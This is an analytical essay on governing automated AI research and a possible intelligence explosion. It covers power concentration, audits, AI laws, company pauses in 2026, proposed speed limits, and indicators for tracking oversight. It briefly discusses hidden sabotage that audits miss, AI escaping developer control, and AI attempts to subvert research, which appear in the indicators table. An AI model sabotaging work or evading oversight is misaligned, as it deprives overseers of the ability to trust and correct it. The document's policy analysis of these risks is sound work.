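Auditing a small sample is enough to detect a general decline in understanding. If nobody understands a fifth of a company's work and auditors check ten pieces at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fail. But if one piece out of 500 contains a hidden flaw, the chance that the auditors look at it is only 2%. These audits, which are still only a proposal, would therefore be much better at keeping staff attentive than at catching a clever saboteur.

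### Power over everyone else

Even an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could be dangerous. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn of a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligent AI. Anyone trying to seize power today needs help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them will refuse or tell a journalist. AI workers might not refuse or alert anyone. As AI replaces researchers, a handful of people could also end up making the decisions about the most dangerous systems.

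Everyone else would have little time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, with other events also moving ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology would speed up much more than people or institutions, so courts and parliaments would probably fall behind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that political elites could temporarily gain much more power during such a period and use it to capture institutions.

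The case for this risk rests mostly on argument, since no company has ever had such a lead. People can also easily exaggerate what a lead in AI research would allow. An AI company depends on others for electricity and chips, and a government can freeze its bank accounts or arrest its executives. A lead in narrow ability alone would be little help in running a country. I think these are strong reasons to doubt that a company could rule the world by itself. They are much weaker if a state controls the company, because the state already has an army and a police force.

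#### Audits and the law

Existing audits don't go very deep. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificates cover model development but evidently didn't prevent the incidents of 2026. Bodkin and colleagues describe a stricter scheme with four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors spend months at the company with deep access to its systems and may interview staff.

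To guard against a takeover by people using AI, auditors would also need to know who can give orders to the strongest internal model and what they ask it to do. A list of the actions that AI may take without human approval wouldn't include this.

| Rule | Status | What it covers inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and send the state summaries of their assessments |
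| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, but the duties mainly concern models on the European market |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with a 72-hour limit for reporting serious incidents |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, from September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

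None of these rules limits how much of its AI research a company may automate, but the laws do cover some internal use. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally that might get around oversight.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk by its effects, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and by a few causes, including cyberattacks and AI that escapes its developer's control. This definition might not cover a company that quietly used obedient AI to gain political influence. The Associated Press reported that the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump, but no court can enforce it.

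#### Shared access

MacAskill and Moorhouse would also like data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to be able to use frontier AI. This would make it harder for any one government or company to cut off the others. Spreading the hardware seems the more robust measure, because a company can stop selling its best model overnight.

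Access to released models also doesn't stop a company from keeping a better one for itself. A government could require developers to offer a model to outsiders within, say, three months of first using it for research. That would limit the company's lead, but it might also force the company to release a model before making it safe.

### The cost of stopping

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

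A company that stops while an equally capable rival continues may only change who builds the dangerous system. But if every developer refused to pause for this reason, none would pause in a close race. Pauses would then be less likely if frontier capabilities were widely distributed. A local explosion could give one developer enough of a lead to pause safely, but that developer would have to know it was ahead, and its rivals might also be hiding their best models.

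Financial commitments make it harder for an AI company to pause training. Anthropic's compute commitments up to 2030 average roughly $4 billion every two weeks, and it owes most of that even if the computers stand idle. While demand for compute exceeds supply, it can recover some of that money during a pause by using the idle chips to serve more customers. It would lose more later if its next model were worse than a rival's and customers left.

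#### The pauses of 2026

Companies did pause in 2026, in spite of these pressures:

- In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. By OpenAI's own account, it also held back its largest planned run of a similar kind until 28 August.
- Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities.
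- In September, after another incident, OpenAI suspended training and most tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the release of a new model.

This is decent evidence that companies can stop despite pressure from investors and rivals. However, the companies stopped after something had gone wrong, most of the pauses lasted weeks, and the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. No developer is known to have stopped for six months because of a warning while a rival carried on. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing that autumn, though its disappointing new model may explain this better than the pauses do.

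#### Pacing the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow the improvement of AI, but not stop it, so that safety work can catch up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risks. He proposes starting with embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

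Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call, but that Musk doubted research itself would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. That might prevent some misuse, but it would do nothing to stop a local explosion and would make one harder to notice. Trailing companies would also have less to copy, so the leader's advantage would grow.

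Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was then preparing to go public and xAI had just raised $20 billion. Their executives may be sincere, but they were asking investors to fund faster progress while warning everyone else about its speed.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, sets out principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily in the meantime. He defends building frontier AI as a way to shape how others build it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to set good standards, and that a company can set standards while in second place. This is a fair criticism, although a company that fell far behind would probably have less influence over the others.

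#### What a speed limit could look like

Ord suggests limits on how much AI may improve each month, or compulsory pauses whenever it reaches certain levels of ability. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the compute that developers use for research into new capabilities, and to make them wait before using a new model for AI research.

The waiting period would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. If a company takes two months to build each generation of AI and every generation doubles the efficiency of its software, efficiency rises 64-fold in a year. If it also has to wait four months before using each new model for research, it completes only two generations and efficiency rises fourfold. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. Inspectors would have to tell AI research apart from ordinary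 programming, which looks much the same.

Tadepalli recommends slowing gains in efficiency before gains in ability, because efficiency is probably what limits an explosion. On his central estimate, a cap that lowered efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in his model, however quickly ability improved. But his plausible range for these returns is 0.45 to 2.52. No cap is needed at the low end, while a cap at the high end would have to cut returns by 60%. A cap would also make AI more expensive for everyone, which would hurt developers with few chips the most.

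Public opposition has also become a crude way of slowing AI development. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition slows only the growth of hardware and favours companies that already have data centres.

### Deciding without data

All of these measures require knowing how fast AI research is speeding up. Without that knowledge, a government could act too early and impose broad rules that do little good, or wait for certainty and find that the leader is already years ahead. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research.

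Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could start tracking. The table groups them by their main use, although some serve several purposes.

| What people want to know | Indicators |
|---|---|
| How much AI research AI could do | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons between people, AI, and people working with AI |
| How much it does in practice | Staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; how the company uses its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |
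| How fast AI is progressing | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result |
| Whether oversight is keeping up | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company catches; tests for misalignment; defects in AI's work, by how closely people had checked it; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

Companies could begin with figures that are easy to collect, such as headcount and the division of compute. Estimating how many defects reviewers miss takes much more work, but would be the most direct measure of the oversight gap.

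Any one of these numbers can be misleading. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff, so compute is 80% of the total. If the same chips then cost 25% more, compute's share rises to 83%, even though AI does no more of the research. Likewise, a company that improves its monitoring may report more attempts at subversion even as its models behave better. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. They would be much more worried if AI took part in more of the major decisions and people also found more defects in its work.

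Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to find out whether a lack of chips or a lack of researchers is holding back progress. Companies could ask their research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. The managers would be guessing, but they know far more about this than outsiders do. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish their total research spending along with an index of their input prices, so that others can tell whether the research has grown or just become more expensive.

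A more basic objection is that nobody knows what level of automation should cause alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish several measures of automation, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has said at what level it would slow down. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One feared that making the line more concrete would make it less relevant to an intelligence explosion.

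The indicators could still be useful without a perfect red line. A company could agree in advance to bring in outside investigators if an indicator reached a certain value, even though that value would not be conclusive. One candidate is the threshold described earlier, a 15% gain in research for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Publishing everything could make the race worse, since a rival that learned how well automation was working would hurry to copy it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company pulling ahead of the rest, which matters most for wide distribution. If four companies kept their usual pace and a fifth became five times as fast, the average would rise by only 80%, so the regulator would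 have to look at each company separately.

### What limits on the leaders could cost

Rules for frontier developers might protect them from competition. If a team of embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year, OpenAI or Google could easily afford it, but a start-up with a budget of $500 million would have to spend 4% of it on the team. Governments can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California largely does. The problem is harder to avoid when the leading companies write the rules together, because companies that agree to slow down also agree not to overtake one another.

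Foreign governments may see the limits as a weapon. Amodei combines a slowdown with restrictions on selling chips to China and stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models, so that China doesn't overtake the United States. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Whatever the motive, these restrictions would close several channels through which advances now spread, making wide distribution less likely even if the rest of the plan made AI safer.

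A slowdown that binds only some countries could also fail to reduce the danger. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If one country slowed down by a year and its closest rival didn't, a less careful developer might build the same dangerous system. But the best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026, which suggests that the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead. That pause would have to be shorter if China eased its shortage of chips.

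Delaying AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The harm from delay is serious, but it is much greater under rules that slow all use of AI than under rules about automated AI research, which would let doctors keep using the models they already have.

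The opposite policy of spreading the most capable AI as widely as possible has its own dangers. Suppose each developer of very dangerous AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 3% a year with three developers and about 18% with 20. The risk per developer may depend on how many there are, though, because a monopolist that nobody can check might behave worse than a company with watchful rivals.

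Much of the risk depends on whether defenders can use new AI abilities before attackers do. An AI that finds weaknesses in software helps both sides, but its developer can give defenders a head start by offering it to them first. The developer can no longer do this once anyone can download the model. Defenders may need a much longer head start against biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months, while a company can fix a program within days.
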